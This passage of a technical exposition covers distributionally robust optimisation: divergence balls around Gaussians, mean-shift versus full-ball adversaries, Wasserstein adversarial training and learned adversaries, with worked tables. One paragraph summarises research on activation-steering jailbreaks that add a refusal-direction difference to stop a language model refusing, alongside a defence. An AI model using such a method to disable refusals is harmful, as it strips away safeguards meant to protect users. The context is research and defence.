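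Whether the radius should grow with $d$ depends on what the shift represents. Whatever the dimension, a shift of length $m$ can move the mean of $z$ by up to $m$ standard deviations along any one direction. If the loss depends mainly on a few directions, a shift of length 1 or 2 is therefore substantial even in a large latent space. If the shift has to cover the change from one typical latent vector to another, the limit on $m$ must grow like $\sqrt d$ and the KL radius like $d$.

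### When the variance changes too

The three balls agree only because the covariance is fixed, and fixing it can exclude the worst-case distribution. In the control problem that Taşkesen and colleagues study, the controller can cancel any predictable shift in the noise, so the worst-case adversary leaves the mean at zero and increases the variance.

Take one dimension, keep the mean fixed and multiply the variance by $s$. The divergences become

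$$\begin{aligned}\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)&=\tfrac12(s-1-\ln s),\\\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)&=\tfrac12\Big(\frac1s-1+\ln s\Big),\\\chi^2(Q\|P)&=\frac{1}{\sqrt{s(2-s)}}-1\quad\text{for }s<2,\text{ and infinite otherwise.}\end{aligned}$$

| Variance factor $s$ | KL | Reverse KL | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.81 | 47.2 | 6.09 |
| 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| 1.5 | 0.047 | 0.036 | 0.155 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.32 | infinite |
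| 100 | 47.2 | 1.81 | infinite |

KL penalises widening more than narrowing by the same factor, and reverse KL penalises narrowing more. With a radius of 0.5, the KL ball allows the variance to be multiplied by a factor between 0.16 and 3.15, and the reverse KL ball allows factors between 0.32 and 6.31. A chi-squared ball of radius 1 allows factors between 0.13 and 1.87.

The chi-squared limit at $s=2$ comes from the tails. The divergence depends on the integral of $q^2/p$, which is proportional to $e^{-z^2(1/s-1/2)}$ when the mean is zero and the base variance is 1. For $s\ge2$ the exponent is no longer negative, so the integral is infinite. *On the Chi square and higher-order Chi distances for approximating f-divergences* (2013) gives the general condition for exponential families, which include Gaussians. If $\theta_P$ and $\theta_Q$ are the natural parameters of the two distributions,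 then $2\theta_Q-\theta_P$ must also be a valid natural parameter. For a pure change of variance, this means $2/s-1$ must be positive.

The two KL balls are fairly close when the radius is small. *On the Properties of Kullback-Leibler Divergence Between Multivariate Gaussian Distributions* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) derives the largest possible KL divergence between two Gaussians when the reverse KL divergence is at most $\varepsilon$. For small $\varepsilon$ this maximum is about $\varepsilon+2\varepsilon^{1.5}$, in any number of dimensions. It is reached when the means are equal and the variances differ in a single direction. At $\varepsilon=0.5$ the exact formula gives 1.73, so a Gaussian on the edge of one ball can be well outside the other.

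Small changes of variance add up across coordinates. Raising every variance by 10% has a KL divergence of only 0.002 in one dimension but 1.2 in 512, and the chi-squared divergence in 512 dimensions is 12.1. Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) ran into this with randomised smoothing, in which a classifier takes a majority vote over copies of the input with added Gaussian noise. They wanted to vary the noise level from one input to another. Suppose the winning class gets a share $p_A$ of the vote at one input, and a neighbouring input uses noise with a smaller variance, by a factor $s$. Their method cannot certify the neighbour if

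$$\frac d2(s-1-\ln s)>-\ln(1-p_A).$$

The left side is the KL divergence for multiplying all $d$ variances by $s$. With a vote share of 99.9%, the neighbour's noise must have at least 95.3% of the original standard deviation for images from the CIFAR-10 dataset, which have 3,072 numbers each, and at least 99.4% for larger images from ImageNet.

An adversary that can change the mean and the variance together may also find a cheaper way to move the mean. The general chi-squared formula, which Sanz-Alonso and Wang prove, is

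$$1+\chi^2(Q\|P)=\frac{|\Sigma|}{\sqrt{|C|\,|2\Sigma-C|}}\exp\!\big(\delta^\top(2\Sigma-C)^{-1}\delta\big),$$

provided that $2\Sigma-C$ is positive definite, meaning that $Q$ has less than twice the base variance in every direction. Otherwise the divergence is infinite. Narrowing $Q$ along the shift makes the exponent smaller, although the factor in front grows. Under reverse KL it pays to widen $Q$ instead, and the best variance factor along the shift is $1+m^2$, which brings the divergence down to $\tfrac12\ln(1+m^2)$. Under KL the mean and covariance terms are separate, so changing the variance only adds to the divergence.

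| Shift $m$ | KL, any variance | Reverse KL, same variance | Reverse KL, best variance | Chi-squared, same variance | Chi-squared, best variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 1.72 | 1.23 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.80 | 53.6 | 13.7 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 1.42 | about 8.9 million | about 10,400 |

In the KL column, "any variance" means the figure is the minimum over all variances. The limit $m\le\sqrt{2\rho}$ therefore gives the largest mean shift possible in the full KL ball, but it understates the largest shift possible in the full reverse KL ball. With a reverse KL radius of 1.42, an adversary that keeps the covariance fixed can shift the mean by 1.7 standard deviations, while one that also widens the Gaussian can shift it by 4.

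## What a mean-shift adversary misses

If $P$ is Gaussian and the loss is linear in the latent variable, restricting the adversary to mean shifts does not change the worst case, because the worst distribution in the whole KL ball is a shifted copy of $P$. For other losses the restriction matters, and it can understate the worst case several hundredfold when failures are very rare.

### Linear losses

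Let $P$ be Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, and let the loss be $\theta^\top z$, where $\theta$ holds the weights that the model gives to the coordinates of $z$. Hu and Hong put this loss into the KL dual. Under $P$ the loss is itself Gaussian, with mean $\theta^\top\mu$ and variance $v=\theta^\top\Sigma\theta$, so

$$\ln E_P\big[e^{\theta^\top z/\lambda}\big]=\frac{\theta^\top\mu}{\lambda}+\frac{v}{2\lambda^2}.$$

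The dual therefore minimises $\theta^\top\mu+\lambda\rho+v/(2\lambda)$. The minimum is at $\lambda=\sqrt{v/(2\rho)}$, which gives

$$\max_{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)\le\rho}E_Q[\theta^\top z]=\theta^\top\mu+\sqrt{2\rho\,\theta^\top\Sigma\theta}.$$

To find the distribution that reaches this value, multiply the density of $P$ by the worst-case weight $e^{\theta^\top z/\lambda}$, a step known as exponential tilting, and complete the square:

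$$e^{-\frac12(z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)+\theta^\top z/\lambda}\;\propto\;e^{-\frac12(z-\mu-\delta)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu-\delta)},\qquad \delta=\frac{\Sigma\theta}{\lambda}.$$

The result is a Gaussian with the old covariance and mean $\mu+\delta$. The Mahalanobis length of $\delta$ is $\sqrt v/\lambda=\sqrt{2\rho}$, the largest shift allowed to a mean-shift adversary. This Gaussian is the unique optimum. *Distributions or Quantiles?* (2026) notes that, in one standardised dimension, $N(\bar\mu,1)$ is the only distribution with mean $\bar\mu$ whose KL divergence from $N(0,1)$ is as low as $\bar\mu^2/2$.

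The same calculation shows why the result holds only for linear losses. In the KL worst case, $\ln L$ equals $\ell/\lambda$ minus a constant, while for a mean shift it is linear in $z$. The two can match only if the loss is also linear in $z$, up to an added constant.

A mean-shift adversary misses little when the loss is nearly linear. Take $\ell=\max(z,0)$ with $P=N(0,1)$ and a KL radius of 0.5. The average loss is 0.40 under $P$, 1.08 under the worst mean shift, and 1.12 under the worst distribution in the full ball. That distribution scales down the negative half of the Gaussian without moving it, and shifts only the positive half. *Distributions or Quantiles?* finds a similar piecewise form for expected shortfall, the average of the losses beyond a chosen quantile. In that problem the adversary must also keep the overall mean at a given value, and the worst density joins two truncated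 Gaussians with different shifts.

Hu and Hong extend the argument to other exponential families, where the worst case under a linear loss also stays in the same family. For a Poisson variable, it is a Poisson distribution with a higher rate.

The theorem depends on the divergence. With a chi-squared constraint, the worst-case weights for a linear loss are a linear function of the loss, cut off at zero, and multiplying a Gaussian density by them does not give another Gaussian. Shifting a Gaussian's mean requires weights that grow exponentially, and the chi-squared divergence penalises the largest of these severely, so the adversary does better with weights that grow linearly. The advantage is modest at radius 1. At radius 53.6, a mean shift moves the average of a standard Gaussian by 2, while the worst case in the full ball moves it by 2.55 and gives zero weight to every outcome below 1.84.

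With reverse KL, the worst case is infinite, as it is for any loss that is unbounded above, because the adversary can move a fixed share of the probability arbitrarily far out.

| Largest mean of $z$, starting from $N(0,1)$ | Mean shift only | Any Gaussian | Full ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL, radius 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chi-squared, radius 1 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Reverse KL, radius 0.5 | 1 | 1.31 | infinite |

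### Quadratic losses and control

Now let the loss be $z^2$, again with $P=N(0,1)$ and a KL radius of 0.5. Tilting $P$ by $e^{z^2/\lambda}$ gives a Gaussian with mean zero and a larger variance $s$. The largest variance this radius allows is about 3.15, which is also the worst-case expected loss. A mean shift of 1 gives an expected loss of only $1+1^2=2$.

The gap widens quickly with dimension. If the loss is the squared length of a 512-dimensional standard Gaussian vector, its average under $P$ is 512. The best mean shift at radius 0.5 raises the average by exactly 1, as it would in any number of dimensions. Increasing every coordinate's variance by 6.4% uses the same divergence and raises the average by about 33.

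For small radii, linear regression can be used to estimate how much a mean-shift adversary misses. Let $R^2$ be the share of the loss's variance explained by a linear regression on the latent vector $z$, fitted to samples from $P$. A mean shift can raise the expected loss by about $\sqrt{2\rho}$ times the standard deviation of the fitted values, while the full KL ball can raise it by about $\sqrt{2\rho}$ times the standard deviation of the loss. The mean-shift adversary therefore achieves a fraction $R$ of the full gain. $R$ is 1 for a linear loss, 0.86 for $\max(z,0)$ and 0 for $z^2$. The regression needs many more samples than $z$ has coordinates, or it will overfit and overstate $R$.

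In some practical control problems, variance matters more than the mean. Suppose a controller subtracts a constant correction $a$ from a disturbance $z$ with variance 1, and the loss is $(z-a)^2$. If the controller knows that $z$ has mean 1, it can set $a=1$ and reduce the expected loss from 2 to 1, but no constant correction can remove extra variance.

Taşkesen and colleagues prove a much more general version for linear-quadratic-Gaussian control, in which a controller steers a linear system from noisy measurements to minimise a quadratic cost. Their adversary has a separate divergence budget for each noise term and may choose noise with any mean and shape. The worst case is still a Gaussian with mean zero, and its variance is at least as large as the assumed variance in every direction. As a practical rule, they suggest scaling up the assumed noise covariance and designing an ordinary controller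 for it. Fochesato and colleagues also find a Gaussian worst case, using one KL ball per time step, but they fix the means at zero to simplify the presentation.

These results concern controllers that have only noisy measurements of the system. When the controller has the full state, robustness can leave the best design unchanged. *Benign Geometry and Distributional Robustness of H2 Synthesis* (Sharifi Kolarijani, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues, 2026) considers independent, zero-mean disturbances that all follow one uncertain distribution, and proves that every controller that is optimal for the standard problem is also optimal for the robust one. For a KL ball, the worst disturbance is still a zero-mean Gaussian, but its covariance changes, which raises the worst-case loss.

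### Rare failures

Suppose a model fails whenever a standard Gaussian $z$ exceeds some threshold, and the KL radius is 0.5. A mean-shift adversary can move the whole distribution one standard deviation towards the threshold. An adversary that can choose any distribution in the KL ball can also multiply the probability of failure while leaving the rest of the distribution almost unchanged.

| Base probability of failure | Worst case, mean shift | Worst case, full KL ball |
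|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 95% |
| 10% | 39% | 50% |
| 1% | 9.2% | 22% |
| 0.1% | 1.8% | 13% |
| One in a million | 0.009% | 5% |

In the 1% row, the full adversary makes each failure about 22 times as likely and everything else about 21% less likely, which moves the mean of $z$ by only 0.57. A mean-shift adversary would need a radius of 1.2 to reach the same 22% failure probability, and about 4.9 to match the bottom row. Most of that divergence arises because shifting a Gaussian far enough to make a distant tail common also makes values near the old centre rare.

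A realistic change in use can cause far more failures than a test based on mean shifts would predict. Suppose that 95% of a generator's noise vectors still follow $P$ and the other 5% come from the part of $P$'s tail that causes the one-in-a-million failure, perhaps because a particular group of users triggers them. The KL divergence from $P$ is about 0.49, so the new distribution is inside the ball of radius 0.5. Its failure rate is 5%, but the mean-shift test would have given a worst case of 0.009%.

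The table assumes that failures lie on one side of a flat boundary, which is the most favourable shape for a mean shift. If a generator with 512 noise coordinates fails on the longest 1% of its noise vectors, the best shift at this radius raises the failure rate only to about 1.1%. The worst distribution in the full ball still raises it to 22%, because the worst case over the full ball does not depend on the shape of the failure region.

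### Why the restriction can help

That insensitivity to shape is also the full ball's weakness, because it causes the collapse for the 0–1 loss, where models with the same base failure rate have the same worst case. Hu and Hong had already proved a version of this for KL and concluded that controlling the ordinary risk may also deal with the ambiguity.

Two models that fail equally often under $P$ have the same worst-case failure rate if the adversary can choose any distribution within the divergence constraint, but their worst cases can differ if it can only shift the mean. Suppose one model fails when $z>2.33$ and another fails when $z$ is above 2.58 or below −2.58. Both fail 1% of the time under $P$. A mean shift towards one of the second model's failure regions moves away from the other, so the second model has a lower worst-case failure rate.

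| Adversary, KL radius 0.5 | Failures in one tail | Failures in two tails |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the mean only | 9.2% | 5.8% |
| Changes the variance only | 9.5% | 14.6% |
| Chooses any Gaussian | 14.7% | 14.6% |
| Chooses any distribution | 22% | 22% |

The second row reverses the ranking, and letting the adversary change both the mean and the variance almost removes the difference. So the two-tailed model's better result under the mean-shift adversary depends on the assumption that the latent distribution will drift in one direction without spreading out, and doesn't show that the model is safer. That assumption is reasonable for a sensor with an unknown bias, but less so for a generator that might meet more varied conditions than before. If nobody knows which kind of change to expect, it would be better to report the rows separately than to pick one.

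### Learned adversaries

An adversary can also have more freedom than a mean shift but less than the full ball. *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig, 2021) uses a neural generative model as the adversary. Its method, parametric DRO, works on text. The adversary is a small language model with parameters $\psi$ that gives a probability $q_\psi(x,y)$ to each sentence $x$ and label $y$. Parametric DRO chooses $\psi$ to maximise the classifier's expected loss subject to $\mathrm{KL}(q_\psi\|p)\le\rho$, where $p$ is the data distribution.

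The classifier trains only on real examples, because early samples from such an adversary may be nonsense. Each example is weighted by $q_\psi(x,y)/q_{\psi_0}(x,y)$, where $q_{\psi_0}$ is a copy of the language model fitted to the ordinary data, so an example counts for more when the adversary has made it more likely.

Enforcing the KL limit exactly is impractical for a neural network, so the method replaces the limit with a fixed penalty per nat. This is the $\lambda$ of the KL dual, held constant. After some approximations, the adversary's ideal target is then the familiar tilted distribution

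$$q^*(x,y)\propto p(x,y)\,e^{\ell(x,y)/\lambda}.$$

Maximising the penalised loss amounts to minimising $\mathrm{KL}(q_\psi\|q^*)$. Doing this directly requires the unknown density $p$ and averages over the adversary's own samples, which give very noisy gradients. Michel and colleagues therefore minimise $\mathrm{KL}(q^*\|q_\psi)$ instead, a step they call "reversing the KL". This step changes only how the adversary learns to imitate $q^*$. It is unrelated to a reverse KL ball, because the penalty that defines $q^*$ is still the ordinary KL divergence from $p$. In practice the adversary trains like any language model, except that each real example has a weight proportional to $e^{\ell/\lambda}$.

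They describe the reversal as "a rather crude approximation", and its error can be large for a mean-shift adversary. Among Gaussians with a fixed covariance, the one that minimises $\mathrm{KL}(q^*\|q_\psi)$ has the same mean as $q^*$. For the model whose 1% failure rate comes from one tail, that mean is 0.57. Shifting by 0.57 raises the failure rate to 4.0%, while the best allowed shift raises it to 9.2%. For the two-tailed model, $q^*$ is symmetric, so the fitted adversary does not shift at all. A flexible language model is less affected because it can represent several groups of hard examples at once.

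The reversal nevertheless made training much more stable. One experiment uses a true mean-shift adversary, a two-dimensional Gaussian with a fixed variance and a movable centre. The data come from two clusters, one 50 times as common as the other, and a linear classifier cannot fit both. Ordinary training got 50% of cases right in the worse cluster. Adversarial training without any KL limit diverged. An approximate limit gave an average of 58% over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 9 points, and the reversed objective gave 64%, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. Overall accuracy fell from 85% to 77%. A mean shift suits this problem well because the rare cases are close together.

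The larger experiments measured accuracy on the group of examples where the classifier did worst, and the classifier had no information about the groups. In the first, the researchers put "so ," in front of 95% of the negative film reviews and 5% of the positive ones, so that a classifier could rely on the prefix instead of the review's content. The other two used tweets that annotators had labelled for toxicity, grouped by that label and by variety of English.

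| Task | Ordinary training | KL reweighting | Learned adversary | Training with known groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews with a planted cue | 2.2% | 28.1% | 35.0% | 67.7% |
| Toxicity, 25,000 tweets | 53.2% | 54.1% | 69.1% | 74.5% |
| Toxicity, 100,000 tweets | 19.6% | 17.5% | 30.3% | 55.2% |

The middle row is the strongest evidence for the method. The 15-point gain over reweighting is many times the variation between runs, and average accuracy stayed at about 70%. A plausible reason is that a language model has to raise the probability of kinds of sentence rather than just the examples the classifier got wrong, which is closer to how real populations differ. On the film reviews, the 7-point advantage over reweighting is only about 1.6 standard errors over five runs, and average accuracy was 8 points lower. These results are from 2021 and use classifiers that are tiny by current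 standards, so they are better evidence about the design of the adversary than about how much a modern model would gain.

The choice of when to stop training strongly affected worst-group accuracy. On the film reviews, keeping the version with the best average validation accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy of zero. Michel and colleagues instead saved adversaries from different stages of training, discarded those with an estimated KL divergence above $\ln 10$ (about 2.3 nats), and kept the classifier with the best worst-case performance against the rest. This raised worst-group accuracy to about 32%. Stopping with knowledge of the groups would have given 51%.

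### Adversaries that choose a hidden starting state

Some systems have a latent variable that is fixed from the start, such as an unknown fault in a machine. *Adversarial Latent-State Training for Robust Policies in Partially Observable Domains* (Ahuja, 2026) studies this case with the game Battleship, where a player fires at a grid to find hidden ships. The adversary chooses the distribution of ship layouts before the first shot and can do nothing afterwards.

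The adversary here may use any mixture of a finite list of distributions, rather than any distribution in a divergence ball. The expected number of shots is linear in the mixing proportions, so against any given player at least one distribution on the list is as bad as any mixture, and a tester only has to check the list. Ahuja also proves a minimax theorem, which says that if the player may randomise over strategies, it makes no difference which side commits first. A mean-shift adversary lacks this property, as in the earlier example of the disturbance with a known mean. Its set of allowed distributions isn't convex, because mixtures of shifted Gaussians are not shifted Gaussians.

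Ahuja also shows that two distributions can have the same marginal distribution for every coordinate and still differ in how hard they are for a fixed strategy. The same effect occurs with Gaussians. Suppose $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent standard Gaussians and the loss is $z_1z_2$. At a KL radius of 0.5, an adversary that changes only their correlation can raise the expected loss from 0 to 0.80, while the best mean shift raises it to 0.5.

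In the experiments, a player trained only on uniformly random layouts needed 10.3 more shots on average when the ships were spread out than on uniform layouts. Training on a fixed mixture of layout distributions cut this gap to 3.1 shots and raised the average on uniform layouts only from 90.0 to 91.3. The exact size of the first gap is doubtful, because the reported average over all games with spread-out ships (100.3 shots) is higher than the reported average over the worst 10% of those games (100 shots), which is impossible. The trained players also performed much worse than the best hand-written strategies.

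Learning the adversary worked less well. The uniform distribution was one of its options, so the true worst case could not be easier than uniform. Yet in four of nine rounds the learned layouts were easier for the current player than uniform ones, by up to 2.2 shots. Ahuja attributes this mainly to too little training of the adversary. In the first round of one run, quadrupling that training changed the layouts from 1.4 shots easier than uniform to 0.1 shots harder. This fits the explanation but is a single comparison.

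## From the Mahalanobis ball to adversarial training

Norm-ball adversarial training adds to each input or activation the worst vector of length at most $\varepsilon$. A mean-shift adversary with a separate Gaussian around each example does nearly the same thing, and each adversary's limit can be converted exactly into the other's. The only difference is that the mean-shift adversary's perturbation also includes Gaussian noise, which it can shift but not eliminate.

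### Converting a KL radius into a shift length

Let $z(x)$ be the latent vector of example $x$, and let its base distribution be $N(z(x),\sigma^2I)$. The Mahalanobis length of a shift $\delta$ is then its ordinary length divided by $\sigma$, and its KL divergence is $\|\delta\|^2/(2\sigma^2)$. A KL limit of $\rho$ therefore permits exactly the shifts with $\|\delta\|\le\sigma\sqrt{2\rho}$. With $\varepsilon=\sigma\sqrt{2\rho}$ the robust objective is

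$$\min_\theta\;E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\;E_{\xi\sim N(0,\sigma^2I)}\,\ell(\theta,z(x)+\delta+\xi,y)\Big].$$

Deleting $\xi$ gives ordinary adversarial training. For $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $\sigma=0.25$, the longest shift has Mahalanobis length $m=2$ and the KL radius is $\rho=2$.

The noise can make the worst case better or worse. Suppose the model fails whenever the latent vector crosses a flat boundary, and take $\varepsilon=0.5$ throughout. A norm-ball adversary always succeeds if the boundary is 0.4 away and never succeeds if it is 0.6 away. The mean-shift adversary gets something in between:

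| Noise $\sigma$ | $m$ | KL radius $\rho$ | Worst failure rate, boundary 0.4 away | Worst failure rate, boundary 0.6 away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 | 2 | 66% | 34% |
| 0.1 | 5 | 12.5 | 84% | 16% |
| 0.05 | 10 | 50 | 98% | 2.3% |
| 0.01 | 50 | 1,250 | 100% | 0% |

As $\sigma$ shrinks with $\varepsilon$ fixed, the objective approaches ordinary adversarial training and the KL radius goes to infinity. In the limit, the base distribution is a single point, and its KL divergence from any shifted copy is infinite, so no finite KL radius reproduces adversarial training on a deterministic activation.

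How small $\sigma$ must be depends on the dimension $d$. If moving $z$ by one unit changes the loss by at most $K$, the two worst cases differ by at most $K\sigma\sqrt d$, because the average length of the noise is at most $\sigma\sqrt d$. In a layer with 4,096 units and $\sigma=0.25$, the noise is about 32 times as long as the longest shift, so a model trained against this adversary may behave quite differently from one that had ordinary adversarial training.

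An adversary that can choose any distribution in the KL ball would tilt the Gaussian by $e^{\ell/\lambda}$ instead of shifting it. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) draws its attacks from a distribution of this form, a Gaussian centred on the image, multiplied by $e^{cf}$, where $f$ is the cross-entropy and $c$ a constant. But its training rule then weights each sample in proportion to $e^{-cf}$, which undoes the tilt. The objective it maximises is a constant minus $c$ times the average cross-entropy under the plain Gaussian. With enough samples, the method is therefore training on noisy images with no adversary, although the paper describes it as a scaled form of adversarial training. With few samples per image, the weights correct the tilt only partly, so the algorithm is more adversarial than its objective. The method increased the share of random perturbations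 that leave the classifier's answer correct, as training on noisy images should.

### One shift for everyone, or one each

The conversion above needs a separate Gaussian for every example. If $P$ is a single Gaussian for the whole population, a shift of its mean moves every latent vector by the same $\delta$, while adversarial training picks a new $\delta$ each time. For the same limit on $\delta$,

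$$\max_\delta E_P[\ell(\theta,z+\delta)]\;\le\;E_P\big[\max_\delta \ell(\theta,z+\delta)\big].$$

The gap depends on whether one direction is bad for everybody. Take again the two models that each fail on 1% of draws from a standard Gaussian, one in the upper tail and the other in both tails, and allow shifts of up to 1:

| Adversary | Failures in one tail | Failures in two tails |
|---|---|---|
| One shift for all draws | 9.2% | 5.8% |
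| A shift for each draw | 9.2% | 11.5% |

When all the failures are in one tail, the adversary gains nothing by choosing each shift separately. When there are failures in both tails, choosing separately doubles the failure rate, because the adversary can push positive values up and negative values down.

Language models seem to have directions in activation space that cause failures on many prompts. *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that subtract the average activation on harmful requests from the average on harmless ones, then add the difference to the activations of a harmful request. This can be enough to stop the model refusing. The defence in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) adds one fixed vector to the activations for every input, which moves a disguised harmful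 request back towards the plain version that the model would refuse. A population-wide mean shift is therefore a realistic adversary for these models, though it cannot exploit weaknesses specific to one prompt.

### Moving points is a worst case over a Wasserstein ball

When $P$ is a set of data points, a KL or chi-squared adversary can change how much each point counts but cannot move it. Adversarial training instead moves the points and keeps their weights fixed. Suppose the data are two equally likely points at 0 and 10. An adversary with a KL radius of 0.2 can change the split from 50–50 to 80–20, but cannot put any probability at 0.9. A norm-ball adversary with $\varepsilon=1$ can move the points to 0.9 and 9.2, but each keeps half of the probability.

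Adversarial training is still distributionally robust optimisation, with a different ball. A coupling of $P$ and $Q$ is a way of pairing a draw $Z$ from $P$ with a draw $Z'$ from $Q$. The ∞-Wasserstein distance $W_\infty(P,Q)$ is the smallest $\varepsilon$ for which some coupling keeps $\|Z-Z'\|\le\varepsilon$ with probability 1. In other words, it is the furthest that any mass has to travel. For a continuous loss,

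$$\max_{Q:\,W_\infty(P,Q)\le\varepsilon}E_Q[\ell(z)]\;=\;E_P\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(z+\delta)\Big].$$

The proof takes one step in each direction. For any $Q$ in the ball, take a coupling that keeps every pair within $\varepsilon$. Then $Z'$ is one of the points that a norm-ball adversary could have reached from $Z$, so

$$E_Q[\ell]=E[\ell(Z')]\le E\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(Z+\delta)\Big],$$

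and the left side of the claim cannot exceed the right. For the other direction, let $T(z)$ be a worst point within $\varepsilon$ of $z$. One exists because the loss is continuous and the norm ball is closed and bounded. Let $Q$ be the distribution of $T(Z)$. Pairing $Z$ with $T(Z)$ shows that $Q$ is in the Wasserstein ball, and its expected loss is exactly the right-hand side. In classification, setting the distance between examples with different labels to infinity stops the adversary from changing labels.

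Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, get adversarial training from a more general dual. If moving mass from $z$ to $z'$ costs $c(z,z')$ per unit and the total budget is $r>0$, the worst case is

$$\inf_{\lambda>0}\Big\{\lambda r+E_P\Big[\sup_{z'}\{\ell(z')-\lambda c(z,z')\}\Big]\Big\}.$$

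If the cost is instead zero within distance $\varepsilon$ and infinite beyond it, the inner maximum is the worst case over the norm ball for every $\lambda$. Letting $\lambda$ go to zero removes the first term, so the result depends on $\varepsilon$ but not on the budget $r$.

A bound on the Wasserstein distance of finite order $p$ limits the average $p$-th power of the distance that points move, so a few points may move much further than the rest. With $p=2$ and a radius of $\varepsilon$, an adversary can keep 99% of the points fixed and move the others by $10\varepsilon$. Every distribution in the ∞-Wasserstein ball is also in the order-2 ball of the same radius, so the order-2 worst case is at least as bad.

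For Gaussians, the Wasserstein and KL balls meet at the mean shifts. Shifting a Gaussian by $\delta$ gives a Wasserstein distance of exactly $\|\delta\|$ for every $p$, since pairing $z$ with $z+\delta$ achieves it and no pairing can beat the distance between the means. With distance in Mahalanobis units, this is $m$. Talagrand's inequality, from 1996, adds that for a Gaussian $P$ every distribution $Q$ satisfies

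$$W_2(P,Q)\le\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)}$$

in the same units. The whole KL ball of radius $\rho$ therefore lies inside the order-2 Wasserstein ball of radius $\sqrt{2\rho}$, and the largest mean shifts lie on the edge of both. Training against the Wasserstein ball protects against everything in the KL ball, at the price of some extra caution. With a KL radius of 0.5, a one-in-a-million failure in the tail of a Gaussian could rise to 5%. In the matching Wasserstein ball it could rise to about 11%, because that is how much of the upper tail the adversary can afford to drag past the threshold.

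### Charging for movement

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, replace the Wasserstein radius with a fixed price $\gamma$ per unit of movement cost:

$$\min_\theta\;E_P\Big[\max_{z'}\big\{\ell(\theta,z')-\gamma\,c(z',z)\big\}\Big].$$

The penalty coefficient $\gamma$ plays the same role as $\lambda$ in the KL dual. Sinha and colleagues choose this form because it can make the inner problem easy. Suppose the penalty is $\gamma$ times half the squared distance, and the gradient of the loss with respect to $z$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. If $\gamma>L$, the subtracted penalty curves downwards faster than the loss can curve upwards, so the expression in braces has a single peak and gradient ascent converges to it quickly. The norm-ball problem has no such guarantee. Sinha and colleagues prove that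 finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard for networks with ReLU units, and they recommend smooth activation functions instead.

The training loop draws an example, uses gradient ascent to find an approximate worst-case $z'$, and takes a gradient descent step on the loss at $z'$. When $\gamma$ is above $L$, it approaches a stationary point of the penalised objective at the usual rate for stochastic gradient descent on a non-convex loss. It took five to ten times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other adversarial methods.

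The condition on $\gamma$ limits how much robustness the method can offer. For the one-dimensional loss $\ell(z)=\tfrac L2z^2$, the worst point is $z'=\gamma z/(\gamma-L)$, so at $\gamma=2L$ the adversary doubles both the distance from the origin and the objective. Both go to infinity as $\gamma$ decreases to $L$. Sinha and colleagues present their guarantees as covering small to moderate robustness, and their method matched or beat the heuristic methods at the small end of that range.

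For small budgets the adversaries differ in how they treat the gradient $g=\nabla_z\ell$, and each adds a simple penalty to the average loss:

| Adversary | Approximate increase in the average loss |
|---|---|
| Norm ball of radius $\varepsilon$ | $\varepsilon\,E_P\Vert g\Vert$ |
| Order-2 Wasserstein ball of radius $r$ | $r\sqrt{E_P\Vert g\Vert^2}$ |
| Price $\gamma$ on half the squared distance | $E_P\Vert g\Vert^2/(2\gamma)$ |
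| Small KL ball of radius $\rho$ | $\sqrt{2\rho\,\mathrm{Var}_P(\ell)}$ |

The first three rows penalise a loss that is steep around the examples, while the KL row penalises a loss that varies between them. With a penalty weight of $\gamma=4$, an example with a gradient of length 0.2 moves by 0.05 and one with a gradient of length 2 moves by 0.5. A norm-ball adversary would move both by $\varepsilon$. A fixed $\gamma$, like a fixed $\lambda$ in the KL dual, lets the radius change during training.

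### Moving and reweighting together

Real changes can do both: some kinds of example become more common, and the examples themselves look different. Birrell and Shen study a divergence that lets the adversary first reweight $P$ into some $\eta$ and then move $\eta$ to $Q$, with one budget $r$ for the two steps:

$$D(Q\|P)=\inf_\eta\{D_f(\eta\|P)+C(\eta,Q)\},$$

where $C$ is the lowest total cost of moving $\eta$ to $Q$. With KL as the f-divergence, the worst case is

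$$\inf_{\lambda>0}\Big\{\lambda r+\lambda\ln E_P\big[e^{\ell_\lambda/\lambda}\big]\Big\},\qquad \ell_\lambda(z)=\sup_{z'}\{\ell(z')-\lambda c(z,z')\}.$$

This is the KL dual with each loss replaced by its penalised worst case. If moving an example by up to $\varepsilon$ carries no penalty and moving it further is forbidden, $\ell_\lambda$ is the ordinary adversarial loss, and the formula reweights attacked examples much as WARDEN does. Birrell and Shen also allow softer limits, where the penalty rises with distance beyond $\varepsilon$, so the adversary leaves the ball only to reach a nearby point that is unusually damaging. They prove that the robust optimum computed from a sample approaches the true one as the sample grows. Their bound includes a term for the complexity of the model class, and this term may well dominate for a large network.

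Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, construct their set by moving the data points and then reweighting them. The smoothed reverse KL ball of Liu, Van Parys and Lam has the same construction, but it uses a tiny movement to repair a statistical guarantee. Liu, Wang and colleagues instead set the Wasserstein limit on movement to the size of the attack that the model should withstand.

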